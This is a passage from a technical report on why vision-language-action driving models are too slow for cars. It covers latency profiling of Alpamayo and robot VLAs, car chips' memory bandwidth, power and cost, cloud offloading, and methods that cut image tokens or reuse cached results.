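| Encoding | one pass over 16 images | 87 ms | 12% |
| Prefill | one pass | 165 ms | 23% |
| Decoding | about 15 passes | 272 ms | 38% |
| Trajectory | 8 passes | 193 ms | 27% |
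| Total | | 717 ms | |

This is the 0.717-second delay in the stopping-distance examples above. It allows 1.4 plans per second, against Zoox's ten.

Generating the reasoning takes longer than any other stage, but removing it wouldn't make the model fast enough. The other three stages take 445 milliseconds in total, including 252 for encoding and prefill, which finish before the model produces any output. Faster text generation helps a driving model less than a chatbot, because a driving model processes thousands of image tokens to generate a sentence, while a chatbot often processes a short question and generates a long reply.

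The trajectory stage is further from its minimum time than decoding is. Its eight steps took 193 milliseconds, or 24 per step, while the action expert's 4.6 gigabytes of parameters take only 2.6 milliseconds to read. This minimum excludes the key-value cache, which the action expert also reads in full at every step, but the cache is small compared with the parameters. After the software was reorganised, each step still took 14 milliseconds. Even a small action expert can evidently take a long time to run, and its parameter count would not have predicted this.

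Li and colleagues ran the same model on four other graphics chips. On Jetson Thor, one plan took 3.77 seconds, in which a car at 50 km/h travels 52 metres. The minimum times for prefill, decoding and trajectory on Thor add up to about 1.2 seconds for this model at 16 bits, so more than half of the 3.77 seconds is avoidable. FlashDrive's full set of changes, which reduce the model's work as well as its overhead, cut the time on Thor to 0.94 seconds.

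Developers often want several candidate paths so that planning software can choose between them. With six trajectories, Alpamayo 1.5 needed 2.6 seconds on the workstation card and 14.6 on Thor. Each additional path added about 380 milliseconds on the workstation card and 2.2 seconds on Thor. The workstation figure is somewhat less than the 465 milliseconds that decoding and trajectory generation take for a single path. This is consistent with the model encoding and reading the images once, then reasoning and generating a path for each candidate, with a modest saving from batching.

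These times are for a model that NVIDIA doesn't intend to put in a car in this form. NVIDIA's *LLM Info*, a fact sheet from August 2026, describes the published Alpamayo models as cloud-side teachers, from which car makers train smaller "student" models for the vehicle. The 14.6 seconds indicate how much computation the student models have to avoid. Measurements of nominally the same model can also differ widely. Li and colleagues timed Alpamayo-R1, since renamed Alpamayo 1, at 704 milliseconds on the workstation card, while NVIDIA reports 99 milliseconds for its road tests.

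### Eighteen robot models on the same computer

Profiling one model isn't enough to tell which design choices make VLAs slow in general. Xu and colleagues compared 18 openly available VLAs on Jetson Thor and on the Ryzen AI Max+ PRO 395, an AMD chip for compact computers. All 18 control robot arms rather than cars, but they are useful because they generate movements in the same ways driving models do, with flow matching, token by token, in one parallel pass, or after written reasoning.

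Every model received the same input from LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks for robot arms: two small camera images, the robot's state and an instruction. The researchers ran each model 20 times to warm up, then timed up to 100 more runs and took the median. They made the program wait for the graphics chip to finish before stopping the clock, since the main processor otherwise moves on while the chip is still working. One model came in two versions that generate actions differently, which brought the total to 19 configurations.

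The researchers split each run into seven stages. Three correspond to encoding, prefill and generating movements, which here includes any written reasoning. The other four are preparing the input on the main processor, copying it to the graphics chip, converting the output back, and a remainder for delays between stages. Published latencies often leave out input preparation, which took 49 of 254 milliseconds for one model, OpenVLA-OFT, on Thor.

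On Thor, the fastest model, X-VLA, took 77 milliseconds to respond and the slowest, VLA-0, took 6.3 seconds, 82 times as long. On the AMD chip, the slowest model took 157 times as long as the fastest. The number of parameters explained 9 per cent of the variation in latency on Thor and 15 per cent on the AMD chip (both on logarithmic scales). For example, GR00T N1.7 has 3.1 billion parameters and VLA-0 has 3.8 billion, but VLA-0 took 53 times as long.

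The number of generation steps accounts for most of that gap. GR00T N1.7 refines a block of 16 actions in a few flow-matching steps of about 16 milliseconds each. VLA-0 writes its actions as decimal numbers, which takes 208 tokens at about 30 milliseconds each. For each token, reading all 3.75 billion parameters from Thor's memory takes 27 milliseconds, so the time per token is already close to the minimum. Fewer tokens, fewer bytes per parameter or faster memory could speed VLA-0 up, but better software would help little.

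Across all the models, a flow-matching step took 4 to 107 milliseconds and a token took 20 to 52. A token therefore takes no longer than many flow-matching steps, but models that write their output need far more tokens than flow-matching models need steps. MolmoAct2 gives the most direct comparison because it can generate actions either way with the same parameters. It took 553 milliseconds with flow matching and 1,275 token by token. When the researchers made DeepThinkVLA skip its written reasoning, its latency fell from 2.4 seconds to 142 milliseconds, but they did not test whether it could still do its tasks.

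Xu and colleagues conclude that developers should cut the number of steps rather than shrink the model. That advice suits a team choosing a design, but size still matters once the design is settled. The minimum time per token grows in proportion to the bytes read, so halving the parameters roughly halves decoding time. Size predicts latency poorly across these 18 models because some need a single pass and others more than 200, and because many repeat only a small action head instead of the whole model.

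Separate measurements support the emphasis on steps. *Beyond LLM Serving* (2026) timed four robot models on an RTX 4090, a desktop graphics card. In the three models that refine their actions step by step, generating actions took 65 to 75 per cent of the time. In the fourth, OpenVLA-OFT, which produces all its actions in one pass, the backbone took most of the time.

Xu and colleagues then tried to make two of the models as fast as possible. Faster software and parameters stored in 4 or 8 bits cut π0.5's time on Thor from 318 to 44 milliseconds and GR00T N1.7's from 119 to 46. The flow-matching steps then took 1.6 to 1.8 times their minimum, close enough that memory bandwidth was the main limit. Image encoding and the longer of the two prefills still took about three to four times their minimum, which suggests that the software was slowing them down.

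A larger share of the time also went to steps that a faster graphics chip doesn't speed up. In GR00T N1.7, preparing the input grew from 12 to 39 per cent of the total time because none of the improvements applied to it. A third of that preparation time was spent waking idle processor cores for small jobs.

### What the robot results leave out about driving

The robot models process two images of 256 by 256 pixels, while Alpamayo processes 16 images for each plan. The results for robot arms therefore probably understate the share of time that encoding and prefill take in a car.

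Xu and colleagues also judge speed by a standard that is too lenient for driving. LIBERO's simulated robot executes one action every 50 milliseconds, so they count a model as keeping up if its latency divided by the number of actions per run is below 50 milliseconds. Ten of the 19 configurations passed on Thor, including the original π0.5, which takes 405 milliseconds per run but produces 50 actions, enough for 2.5 seconds of movement. The arm always has actions to execute, but it can't respond to anything new during those 405 milliseconds.

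By the same standard, Alpamayo 1.5 would keep up on Thor, since it produces a 6.4-second path every 3.8 seconds. But a car following that path would still drive for seconds without reacting to a pedestrian who stepped out in the meantime. The relevant figure for a car is how long each run takes, regardless of how many seconds of movement it produces.

The benchmark also measured how much latency varies with the scene. Over 24 frames of one task, the spread in latency was 2 per cent of the median for π0.5, which runs a fixed number of steps. For four configurations in which the number of tokens depends on the scene, the spread ranged from 12 to 122 per cent. A driving model whose output length varies with the scene would have the same weakness.

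### Latencies of earlier driving models

*AutoMoT* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares its own driving model with three earlier ones. The table adds the time Li and colleagues measured for Alpamayo 1.5 on the RTX 5090, a consumer graphics card, and the distance a car covers at 50 km/h while a model runs once.

| Model | Latency | Graphics chip | Distance at 50 km/h |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimLingo | 430 ms | RTX 5090 | 6 m |
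| Alpamayo 1.5, one trajectory | 878 ms | RTX 5090 | 12 m |
| AutoVLA, fast mode | 1,072 ms | unknown | 15 m |
| OpenEMMA | 7,683 ms | RTX 5090 | 107 m |
| AutoVLA, slow mode | 10,518 ms | unknown | 146 m |

OpenEMMA is an open-source version of EMMA, a research model from Waymo that writes its planned path as text. AutoVLA can either output a path directly or reason in words first, which makes it about ten times slower. Huang and colleagues could not run AutoVLA because its developers had not released the trained model, so they copied its figures from the original paper, which doesn't name the chip. AutoVLA's two rows therefore can't be compared closely with the others. The comparison between its two modes is more reliable, assuming its developers timed both on the same hardware.

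None of these models comes close to 0.14 seconds, even though the RTX 5090 has more than six times Thor's memory bandwidth. They would be even slower on a computer like Thor, where Alpamayo 1.5 took 4.3 times as long as on the RTX 5090.

Huang and colleagues report that their own model takes 117 milliseconds on the RTX 5090 when it reads the scene afresh for every plan. Reading the scene into the key-value cache takes 80 milliseconds, and producing decisions and a path takes 37. The researchers have an interest in showing a large gap between their model and AutoVLA, and the comparison favours them because their figure includes no time for written reasoning. It should therefore be compared with AutoVLA's fast mode rather than its slow one.

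On the H800, the model in *AUGUstus* produces a path in less than 100 milliseconds but takes about 4.5 seconds to write a 166-token explanation, or 27 milliseconds per token. Its developers switch the explanation off when speed matters.

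## The memory, power and cost limits of a car's computer

Most driving models that run in a few tenths of a second do so on desktop or data-centre graphics chips. A car's computer is weaker because it has to run off the car's battery, stay cool in a closed vehicle and cost little enough to go into every car on the production line. The model also has to share that computer with the rest of the driving software.

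### Car chips and a data-centre chip

NVIDIA's *DRIVE AGX Developer Kits* lists the memory and speed of its Orin (also called Orin-X) and Thor chips. Some carmakers now design their own chips. *M100* (Xie, Mao and colleagues, 2026) describes the one that the Chinese company Li Auto developed, and a June report by Internet Info Agency (2026) gives figures for its rival NIO's NX9031. The table compares these chips with the H100, a data-centre chip whose figures come from SemiAnalysis' *Chip Specifications*.

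| Chip | Memory | Memory bandwidth | 8-bit operations per second | Power | Price |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA Orin-X | 32 GB | 200 GB/s | 254 trillion | 15–60 W | – |
| NVIDIA Thor | 64 GB | 273 GB/s | 1,000 trillion | 40–130 W | $2,999 |
| Li Auto M100 | 64 GB | 273 GB/s | – | – | – |
| NIO NX9031 | – | 546 GB/s | 1,000 trillion | – | – |
| NVIDIA H100 | 80 GB | 3,350 GB/s | 1,979 trillion | up to 700 W | about $40,000 |

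The power figures for Orin and Thor come from ServeTheHome's *NVIDIA Jetson AGX Thor Developer Kit Hands-on Blackwell for Robotics* and apply to the versions NVIDIA sells for robots. A complete Thor developer computer for cars draws 350 watts, according to NVIDIA. Thor's $2,999 price, which TechRepublic's *Nvidia’s Jetson AGX Thor ‘Robot Brain’ Is Now Available* reported at its launch, is also for the robot version, which has 128 gigabytes of memory. Carmakers negotiate their own prices, so this figure is only a rough guide. *Managing Bandwidth* (2024) gives the price of the H100 and notes that a new Tesla cost less, about $30,000.

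Data-centre hardware also lacks the safety certification that a driverless car needs, according to *AV Compute*, written by engineers at Cruise, General Motors' former robotaxi company.

### Why operations per second mislead

Thor performs about four times as many operations per second as Orin but reads only about a third more bytes per second from memory. Switching from Orin to Thor can therefore make work limited by arithmetic up to four times as fast, but text generation speeds up much less because it is limited by memory bandwidth. The minimum time per token for Alpamayo's backbone falls only from 82 to 60 milliseconds.

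These chips compute much faster than they read memory. Thor can perform about 3,700 operations in the time it takes to read one byte, compared with 1,270 for Orin and 590 for the H100. Decoding with 8-bit parameters needs only about two operations per byte. NIO's chip matches Thor in operations per second but has twice the memory bandwidth, so it could in principle generate text twice as fast.

A chip's advertised speed also depends on how its maker counts operations. NVIDIA advertises the robot version of Thor at 2,070 trillion operations per second, counting 4-bit operations and assuming that the chip can skip half of them because they involve zeros. Without the skipping, the speed is halved, and using 16-bit numbers divides it by another four, to about 259 trillion, an eighth of the advertised speed.

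Arithmetic speed matters for networks that use each parameter many times. Xie and colleagues compared the M100 with Thor-U, a version of Thor with the same memory bandwidth as the M100, on UniAD, a driving network that detects, tracks and predicts objects largely in parallel. UniAD's image-processing part has 30 million parameters and performs about 2.4 trillion multiply-and-add operations per frame, so it uses each parameter about 80,000 times per frame. With the same power budget, the M100 ran the camera and perception stages at 30 frames per second, while Thor-U ran them at 7.9.

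Xie and colleagues attribute the difference to software that plans in advance how data moves through the chip, which keeps the arithmetic units busy. They all work for Li Auto, which had an incentive to tune the software for its own chip more carefully than the version for Thor. Even so, the result shows that two chips with equal bandwidth can differ widely on parallel work. The result doesn't apply to text generation, which the researchers describe as limited by memory.

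### From computing heat to lost range

A computer turns nearly all the electricity it uses into heat. Lin and colleagues found in 2018 that the temperature in parts of a car outside the passenger cabin can reach 105 °C, while a typical processor has to stay below 75 °C, so they concluded that the computer should go in the air-conditioned cabin. Without extra cooling, a 1-kilowatt computer would heat the cabin by 10 °C in a minute. The air conditioning needs about 77 watts to remove every 100 watts of heat.

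A processor and three graphics chips at full load would cut the driving range of a Chevrolet Bolt, an electric car, by an estimated 6 per cent. Including cooling and storage for detailed maps, the loss would be 11.5 per cent. With cooling in the same proportion, an H100 running at 700 watts would draw about 1.2 kilowatts in total.

Yu and colleagues calculated the effect on working time for PerceptIn's small shuttles in 2020:

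lost driving time = *E*/*P*V − *E*/(*P*V + *P*AD),

where *E* is the energy in the battery, *P*V the power that the vehicle uses without self-driving equipment and *P*AD the power of that equipment. With a 6-kilowatt-hour battery, 600 watts for the vehicle and 175 for the equipment, driving time fell from 10 hours to 7.7. A second server would have cost another 0.3 hours even while idle, since it draws 31 watts doing nothing. At a tourist site where the shuttles ran ten hours a day, that meant 3 per cent less revenue.

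Current robotaxis use far more power. Waymo's Jaguar cars, which have 29 cameras and five lidar units, use about 1 kilowatt for self-driving, according to InsideEVs' *Autonomous Driving Tech Is Power-Hungry. Can Modern EVs Really Handle It?*. The electric-car maker Rivian is aiming for about 1.1 kilowatts in its robotaxis, which comes to 22 kilowatt-hours over a 20-hour shift. Kay Stepper, who runs autonomous driving at Lucid, another electric-car maker, told InsideEVs that the industry is working towards 500 watts.

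Self-driving equipment reduces a car's range more at low speeds. Suppose a car uses 200 watt-hours to move one kilometre. In city traffic averaging 20 km/h, equipment that draws 1 kilowatt adds 50 watt-hours per kilometre and cuts the range by a fifth. At 100 km/h, it adds 10 watt-hours per kilometre and cuts the range by about 5 per cent. Robotaxis mostly drive in cities, so they lose more range.

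The car's sensors also add weight and air resistance. Motional's self-driving version of Hyundai's Ioniq 5 had an official range of 168 miles, compared with 303 for the consumer version, and the computer alone could not account for that gap.

Some of the power goes toward safety rather than speed. Lucid's robotaxis carry two high-performance computers in case one fails. A developer can't count on the second to make the model faster, because the car must still drive safely with only one.

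### The price of chips and memory

A faster memory system is expensive, and in 2026 ordinary memory became expensive too. Financial News (2026), citing Morgan Stanley, reported in July that prices for DRAM, the main working memory of computers, had risen about sixfold in a year. AI data centres drove much of the demand. Cars account for only about a tenth of DRAM sales, so carmakers have little bargaining power.

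Bouchaud and S (2025), analysts at S&P Global, estimated that memory cost an average of about $24 in a very small car in 2025 and more than $150 in a premium car with advanced automation. A sixfold price rise would take that $150 to $900. By March 2026, carmakers had reported a smaller increase of 1,000 to 3,000 yuan (roughly $140 to $420) for each electric or hybrid car in China (Internet Info Agency, 2026). The Chinese carmaker BYD raised the price of its driver-assistance option by 20 per cent, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI memory shortage is now increasing the price of cars*.

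Cars with more automation carry more memory, so the companies most likely to put a language model in a car are also the most exposed to the memory shortage. S&P Global (2026) names Tesla and the Chinese electric-car start-ups. The shortage has already changed engineering plans. In Gasgoo's *Rising memory chip prices keep automakers under pressure for another year*, an expert at a Chinese supplier of driving software said one answer was to redesign the model to run in 32 gigabytes instead of 64.

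Carmakers also design their own chips to save money. Rivian's chief executive told Transport Topics that his company's new processor had cut costs by "hundreds of dollars per vehicle", and Pandaily's *Nio's Shenji NX9031 Chip Begins First External Technology Licensing* (2025) put the potential saving from NIO's chip at 10,000 yuan. These savings cover the cost of developing a chip only if the company sells many cars.

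### Sharing the computer with other driving software

A model that fits on a chip by itself may not fit alongside the car's other software. Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Block-Layer Parallel Inference for Vision-Language-Action on Hybrid Architectures*, tested this in a real vehicle. They installed an NVIDIA L20, a data-centre graphics chip with 48 gigabytes of memory, and used it to run the open-source driving stack Autoware with the planner switched off. They then tried to add Orion, a VLA, to do the planning.

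Autoware used 7.8 gigabytes of memory and Orion needed about 45. Together they needed almost 5 gigabytes more than the graphics chip had, so Orion could not run. The researchers kept the vision encoder and the first 16 layers of the language model on the graphics chip and moved the other 16 layers to the main processor. Memory use on the graphics chip fell to 37 gigabytes, and the two programs ran at the same time.

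The split version produced a new path every 530 milliseconds. The researchers call this figure latency, but it matches their rate of 1.89 paths per second, so it is the interval between outputs. Each frame takes longer because it has to pass through both processors in turn. On the test bench, without Autoware, the two stages took 408 and 390 milliseconds. By the researchers' formula, a frame then needs about 0.8 seconds from start to finish, compared with 0.52 seconds for the original model on the graphics chip alone. At 50 km/h, the car would travel 11 metres in that time instead of 7.

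The split therefore let Orion run but made it slower to react. It would help even less on a typical car chip. Moving layers off the L20 frees space because the L20 and the main processor have separate memory. On Orin, Thor and the M100, the main processor and the accelerator share one pool of memory, so moving layers between them frees neither space nor bandwidth. By memory size alone, Orion and Autoware would fit into Thor's 64 gigabytes but not into Orin's 32.

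Sharing the computer also slows a model when everything fits in memory. MindDrive, a smaller VLA, took 443 milliseconds per frame on the test bench and 546 while running alongside Autoware, about a quarter longer. Autoware's load varies with traffic. Cruise's engineers described the same effect in their cars, where a slow computation increased competition for the hardware and could further delay other tasks. Latency measured on an otherwise idle computer is therefore a best case.

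One remedy is to reserve part of the chip for driving. In its UniAD test, Li Auto gave the driving network 8 of the M100's 14 computing clusters and kept the other 6 for functions such as the car's displays. The clusters still read from the same memory, so a task that uses a lot of memory bandwidth on some clusters can slow the others.

### Running the model in a data centre

A car with a mobile connection could send its sensor data to a data centre and receive a path in return. *Managing Bandwidth* argues for doing this with some driving tasks. In its example, a large object-detection network takes 1,955 milliseconds to run on Orin. An H100 in a data centre runs it in 101 milliseconds, and sending the image and receiving the result takes another 83. The total of 184 milliseconds is less than a tenth of the time on Orin.

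The example sends one compressed image to a nearby data centre and assumes an upload speed of 200 megabits per second. The 5G standard aims to give nearly all users at least 50 megabits per second. At that speed, the image would take about 0.3 seconds to arrive, about twice the 0.14 seconds available for the whole frame. A self-driving car's sensors produce more than 8 gigabits per second, so even at 100 megabits per second, the usual target for 5G uploads, one second of raw data would take more than 80 seconds to send.

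Compression and careful selection of data shrink that gap, but a VLA needs images from several cameras. Sending four images as large as the one in the example would take about 0.3 seconds at 200 megabits per second, not counting the model's running time.

Connections also drop out in tunnels, in crowded areas and between masts. *Managing Bandwidth* therefore proposes that the car always run its own smaller model and use the data centre's answer only when it arrives in time. Under that plan, the on-board computer still has to drive safely without a connection, so the remote model can improve the driving but can't replace the model in the car.

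Cost is less of an obstacle to cloud computing than delay. Renting an H100 cost $2.49 an hour in 2024, and many cars could share one because the average American drives about an hour a day. *Managing Bandwidth* puts the total cost at $3.88 per hour of driving, but it uses a data price from the cheapest tenth of countries. At American consumer prices, sending 50 megabits per second cost $16.88 an hour, although a large fleet would probably pay less.

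### Cars already on the road

Software developers can update a data centre in months, but the average car on American roads was 12.5 years old in 2023. A model that needs Thor's memory bandwidth is of no use in a car with an older chip.

Elon Musk acknowledged in April 2026 that Tesla cars with the Hardware 3 computer cannot drive without supervision. He said that "memory bandwidth is the choke point" and that the newer Hardware 4 has eight times as much, according to Tesla North's *Tesla Confirms HW3 Lacks Unsupervised FSD Capability; Plans Hardware Upgrades and “Micro-Factories”* (2026). An earlier analysis by SemiAnalysis put the increase at about 3.3 times per chip, so the ratio is uncertain.

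Tesla installed Hardware 3 in millions of cars from early 2019 to early 2023, according to Bloomberg's *Musk Offers Amends for Teslas Lacking the Ability to Self-Drive* (2026). Tesla is offering buyers of its self-driving software a discount on a newer car or a replacement computer.

Retrofitting is easier for a robotaxi operator, which owns its cars and can call them in. Private owners often skip even free safety repairs, and *Managing Bandwidth* cites recall completion rates of 52 to 64 per cent. Carmakers that want to keep older cars up to date therefore have to fit the model to the computer already in the car, as the Chinese carmaker XPeng did for Orin-X, and maintain a separate version for each generation of chip.

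## Cutting the camera data the model has to read

A driving model has to process its camera images before it can plan anything. In Alpamayo 1.5, encoding and prefill took about a third of the time for each plan. Developers can shorten this work by collecting the image information in a grid laid over the ground, by compressing the images into fewer tokens, or by keeping results from earlier frames. These methods discard or reuse information, so they can miss a small or distant object.

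### A grid of queries over the ground

The grid method grew out of object detection. In full attention, the network scores every query against every position in the images. Zhu, Su and colleagues (2020), in *Deformable DETR*, give the cost as

*q·d²* + *p·d²* + *q·p·d*,

where *q* is the number of queries, *p* the number of image positions and *d* the length of each vector. For images, the last term dominates, and it grows with the square of *p* if every image position is also a query. That makes high resolution very expensive, and detectors need high resolution to find small objects.

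Zhu and colleagues proposed deformable attention, which gives each query a reference point in the image. From the query's own vector, the network computes a few offsets from that point and a weight for each. It then adds up the image features at those few places, multiplied by their weights, and ignores the rest of the image. The cost becomes

2*q·d²* + min(*p·d²*, *q·s·d²*),

where *s* is the number of places sampled for each query. The product of *q* and *p* has gone, so the work grows at most in proportion to the number of image positions.

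*BEVFormer* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2022) applied this to six cameras around a car. The network has a fixed grid of 200 by 200 learned queries, each representing a square of ground 0.512 metres wide. For each square, the network takes four points at different heights and uses the cameras' known positions and angles to calculate where those points appear in the images. It then samples a few places around each point, using only the cameras that cover the square. The result is a bird's-eye view of the scene, which other parts of the software use to detect objects and map lanes.

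The six cameras supply about 44,000 image positions across three resolutions. With vectors of 256 numbers, the two formulas give about 450 billion multiplications per layer for full attention and about 8 billion for deformable attention. To test full attention, BEVFormer had to shrink the grid to 100 by 100 and use a single resolution. Training still took about 36 gigabytes of graphics memory, compared with 20 for deformable attention.

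The six layers that fill the grid took 130 milliseconds on a V100, an older data-centre chip. A version with one layer took 25 milliseconds, and its score on nuScenes, a public set of driving recordings, fell from 0.517 to 0.501. The smallest version took 7 milliseconds and scored 0.478. But the network that first extracts features from the images took about 390 milliseconds in every version, so the smallest version cut the total time by only about a quarter.

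A fixed grid also has a fixed range. BEVFormer's grid ends 51.2 metres from the car, but a car at 120 km/h needs 79.4 metres for braking alone. On a second dataset, the developers extended the grid to 75 metres, which is still too short. Doubling the range in every direction while keeping the grid squares the same size quadruples the number of queries. Even within range, the developers noted a few mistakes on small and remote objects, which an overall detection score can hide. A better test counts missed objects by distance, out to the stopping distance at the car's top speed.

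Carmakers and suppliers still use networks of this type. UniAD, which Li Auto ran on its M100 chip, builds a bird's-eye-view grid, and NVIDIA's *BEVFormer Model Overview*, updated in July 2025, presents BEVFormer as an example for deployment. But the grid is a poor direct input for a language model, because its 40,000 squares would produce far more tokens than the images.

### Three planes instead of a list of patches

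By default, the vision encoder in *Alpamayo-R1* cuts an image of 448 by 280 pixels into 640 patches and merges them into 160 tokens. Seven cameras would therefore produce 1,120 tokens for one moment, and four moments would produce 4,480.

The model can also use a more compact method, which Ivanovic, Saltori and colleagues (2025) describe in *Efficient Multi-Camera Tokenization with Triplanes for End-to-End Driving*. It represents the space around the car as three flat grids: one seen from above, one from the side and one from the front. The network starts with a block of 96 by 96 by 48 query points and fills them from the images with deformable attention. Averaging the block along each of its dimensions gives the three planes. The software then cuts the planes into patches of 8 by 8 cells and turns each patch into a token:

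12 × 12 + 12 × 6 + 12 × 6 = 144 + 72 + 72 = 288 tokens.

This token count does not depend on the number of cameras or the image resolution. With seven cameras, it comes to about 41 tokens per image, roughly a quarter of the usual 160.

Building the planes takes time, so a small cut in tokens doesn't make the model faster. Ivanovic and colleagues tested a model with a billion parameters and four front cameras. A version with 104 tokens per image, about a third fewer than usual, ran no faster than the ordinary model. A version with 45 tokens per image was much faster, saving up to about half the time with many cameras and frames. On an A100 data-centre chip, a model with 7 billion parameters could process seven cameras and four frames three times a second. That is well short of ten plans a second, and a car's chip is weaker.

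Developers usually measure the effect on driving with minADE, the average distance in metres between the path a person drove and the closest of the model's predicted paths. In the four-camera comparison in *Alpamayo-R1*, using 104 tokens per image made this error 3 per cent lower than with ordinary tokens, and using 45 made it 4 per cent higher. Ivanovic and colleagues also let their models drive through 75 difficult scenarios in simulation. The 45-token version left the road in two of them (2.7 per cent) and the ordinary version in three (4 per cent), a difference too small to show an improvement.

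The planes reach 180 metres in every direction, so range is less of a problem than with BEVFormer, but the cells further from the car are coarser. The number of cells is also fixed, however many pixels the cameras produce. When the researchers retrained the planes on images with 3.6 times as many pixels, the quality of the pictures reconstructed from the planes fell from about 29 to 28 decibels, but the planning error didn't change.

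Sharper cameras should help mainly with distant objects, so the extra detail either didn't matter in the test scenes or never reached the planner. An engineer can't tell which from the average error, but can find out by rendering the scene from the planes and checking whether a distant pedestrian is still in it.

### Letting the network choose what to keep

Yang, Chen and colleagues (2025) dropped the fixed geometry in *Towards Efficient and Effective Multi-Camera Encoding for End-to-End Driving*. They argue that evenly spaced cells are a poor match for camera images because nearby objects cover many pixels and distant ones very few.

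Their encoder, Flex, adds a set of learned "scene tokens", usually 900, to the image tokens from all cameras and time steps. A small eight-layer transformer processes the combined list, and every token can exchange information with every other. Flex then discards the image tokens and passes only the scene tokens to the language model. Neighbouring cameras overlap and successive frames look much alike, so the same parked car may appear in a dozen images. Compressing all the images together allows the network to encode the car once.

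With two cameras and nine moments, Flex cut the input from 2,880 tokens to 900. The model processed 41 clips a second instead of 19, and its minADE fell from 0.80 to 0.76 metres. These speeds measure throughput, not how long a car would wait for one plan. In the *Alpamayo-R1* comparison, Flex used as few as 8 tokens per image, a twentieth of the usual number, and its error was still 2 per cent lower than with ordinary tokens. Flex added 61.6 million parameters in that comparison, less than 1 per cent of the size of Alpamayo 1.5's backbone. Full attention over thousands of image tokens is practical in a network that small.

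Flex predicted paths more accurately than the model without compression only when the researchers trained both models to predict a path from every moment in a clip. Its error was then 0.83 metres, compared with 0.86. Under ordinary training, with one predicted path per clip, Flex's error was 0.99 metres, compared with 0.89 for the model without compression. Adding Flex to a team's existing training could therefore make its model drive worse.

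Training decides what the scene tokens keep, so Yang and colleagues checked which parts of the images the tokens draw on. Some concentrated on the car's destination, others on lane markings or the road ahead, and few on the sky. This is sensible for ordinary driving, but training rewards the network for keeping what usually affects the car's path, so the tokens may leave out things that rarely do, such as a cyclist at the edge of a side camera's view.

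The published tests don't show whether Flex loses such a cyclist. With seven cameras, its speed advantage grew to 3.4 times and accuracy held up, but the researchers acknowledge that the two front cameras cover most of their test scenes. Testing for the problem would require scenes where the decisive object appears only in a side or rear camera.

### Deleting tokens after encoding

Pruning leaves the vision encoder unchanged and deletes some of its tokens before the language model processes them. It shortens prefill but not encoding, and some versions need no retraining. *Alpamayo-R1* mentions it as a further option, and *MVPruner* (2026) and *ST-Prune* (2026) develop it for driving models with several cameras.

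An example from *ST-Prune*, with six cameras and five successive frames, shows the risk of pruning. An earlier method, DivPrune, kept about the same share of tokens from every camera and frame, so old frames and repetitive background took up as much of the token budget as the current scene. When the researchers asked the models to locate a small object at the edge of one image, only the model with ST-Prune named the right camera and placed the object correctly. The researchers chose this example themselves, but the question is a good test for any pruning method.

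*Object-Centric Vision Token Pruning for Vision Language Models* (2025) reports similar failures on everyday photographs. The method is designed to keep at least one token per object, but it had trouble with very small or faint objects. In one picture, it kept the grass around a fence but dropped the fence itself, which would matter more to a car.

NVIDIA's researchers recommend ordinary tokens for a few cameras and a short history, three planes for more cameras, and Flex for many cameras with a long history. They kept ordinary tokens as the default and mostly used two front cameras in their own experiments. This may partly explain why encoding and prefill took 20 of the 99 milliseconds NVIDIA measured, compared with 252 milliseconds for Alpamayo 1.5 with four cameras.

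### Reusing results from earlier frames

Consecutive plans share most of their input. When Alpamayo 1.5 starts a new plan, the software has already processed three of the four frames from each camera, so if it encodes all four, 75 per cent of that work is repeated.

BEVFormer, from 2022, reuses earlier results. It saves the previous bird's-eye view, shifts it to allow for the car's own movement, and lets each query draw on both the saved view and the new images. This also improves accuracy, because a single frame contains little information about speed. Adding this memory cut the average error in the estimated speed of other road users from 0.84 to 0.38 metres per second. It also raised the share of objects the network detected by over 6 percentage points among those at least 60 per cent hidden.

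FlashDrive, from Li and colleagues, does something similar with the key-value cache. It encodes only the four newest images and keeps the stored keys and values of the older ones. Two details of the model make this harder than adding tokens to the end of a list:

- Alpamayo lists all the frames from one camera before those from the next, so the new images belong in four different places. FlashDrive inserts each at the end of its camera's block and restricts which tokens can draw on which, to preserve the original order.
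- The model marks each key with its place in the list by rotating the vector through an angle. When the window moves forward, the older frames move up and their stored angles are wrong. FlashDrive therefore stores the keys before rotation and rotates them again for every plan.

After the researchers reorganised the software, reuse cut encoding on the workstation card from 40.5 to 12.0 milliseconds and prefill from 188 to 60 milliseconds. The total time for one plan fell from 513 to 356 milliseconds.

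The stored results only approximate those of a full pass. In a full pass, the results for the second camera's older frames can include information from the first camera's newest frame, which comes earlier in the list. The stored results for those older frames lack this information because the software computed them before the newest frame existed. They also contain information from frames that have since left the window. These differences raised the average error of a single predicted path from 1.72 to 2.04 metres, and the error of the best of six paths from 0.77 to 0.96 metres.

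Li and colleagues found that the damage was mainly in the action expert, which generates the trajectory. The written reasoning depends mostly on the latest tokens, but the action expert uses the whole cache, so small errors anywhere in the cache affect it. They therefore left the backbone unchanged and retrained only the action expert. In each training example, the model first processed several successive windows of recorded driving with the reused cache, so that errors built up as they would on the road. The researchers then corrected the action expert on the last window. The error for a single path fell back to 1.73 metres and the best-of-six error to 0.79 metres.

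Retraining the backbone instead gave a much larger error, 4.69 metres for a single path. This is probably because the unchanged action expert had not been trained to use the cache that the retrained backbone produced.

Engineers can detect stale memory by running the same frames twice, once with the reused cache and once from scratch, and comparing the paths. Li and colleagues compared errors this way on 100 clips, each with 120 successive windows, or about 12 seconds of driving. Longer drives would be a harder test, particularly with abrupt changes such as leaving a tunnel.

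In simulation, the full FlashDrive model collided in 15 per cent of clips, compared with 19 per cent for the original model, and left the road in 32 per cent, down from 41. However, it faced the wrong way for its lane in 51 per cent, up from 45, though Li and colleagues consider this measure unreliable near junctions. The simulation tested all of FlashDrive's changes together, so these results don't isolate the effect of reuse.

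### How much prefill time each method saves on Thor

The minimum times calculated earlier for Jetson Thor also show how far it is worth cutting tokens. The table assumes seven cameras, four moments and Alpamayo 1.5's backbone at 16 bits per parameter. It counts only image tokens and leaves out the time needed to encode the images.

| Method | Tokens to process per plan | Minimum prefill time on Thor |
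|---|---|---|
| Ordinary tokens, 160 per image | 4,480 | 285 ms |
| Flex, 50 per image | 1,400 | 89 ms |
| Three planes, 288 per moment | 1,152 | 73 ms |
| Ordinary tokens, three of four frames reused | 1,120 | 71 ms |
| Flex, 8 per image | 224 | 60 ms |

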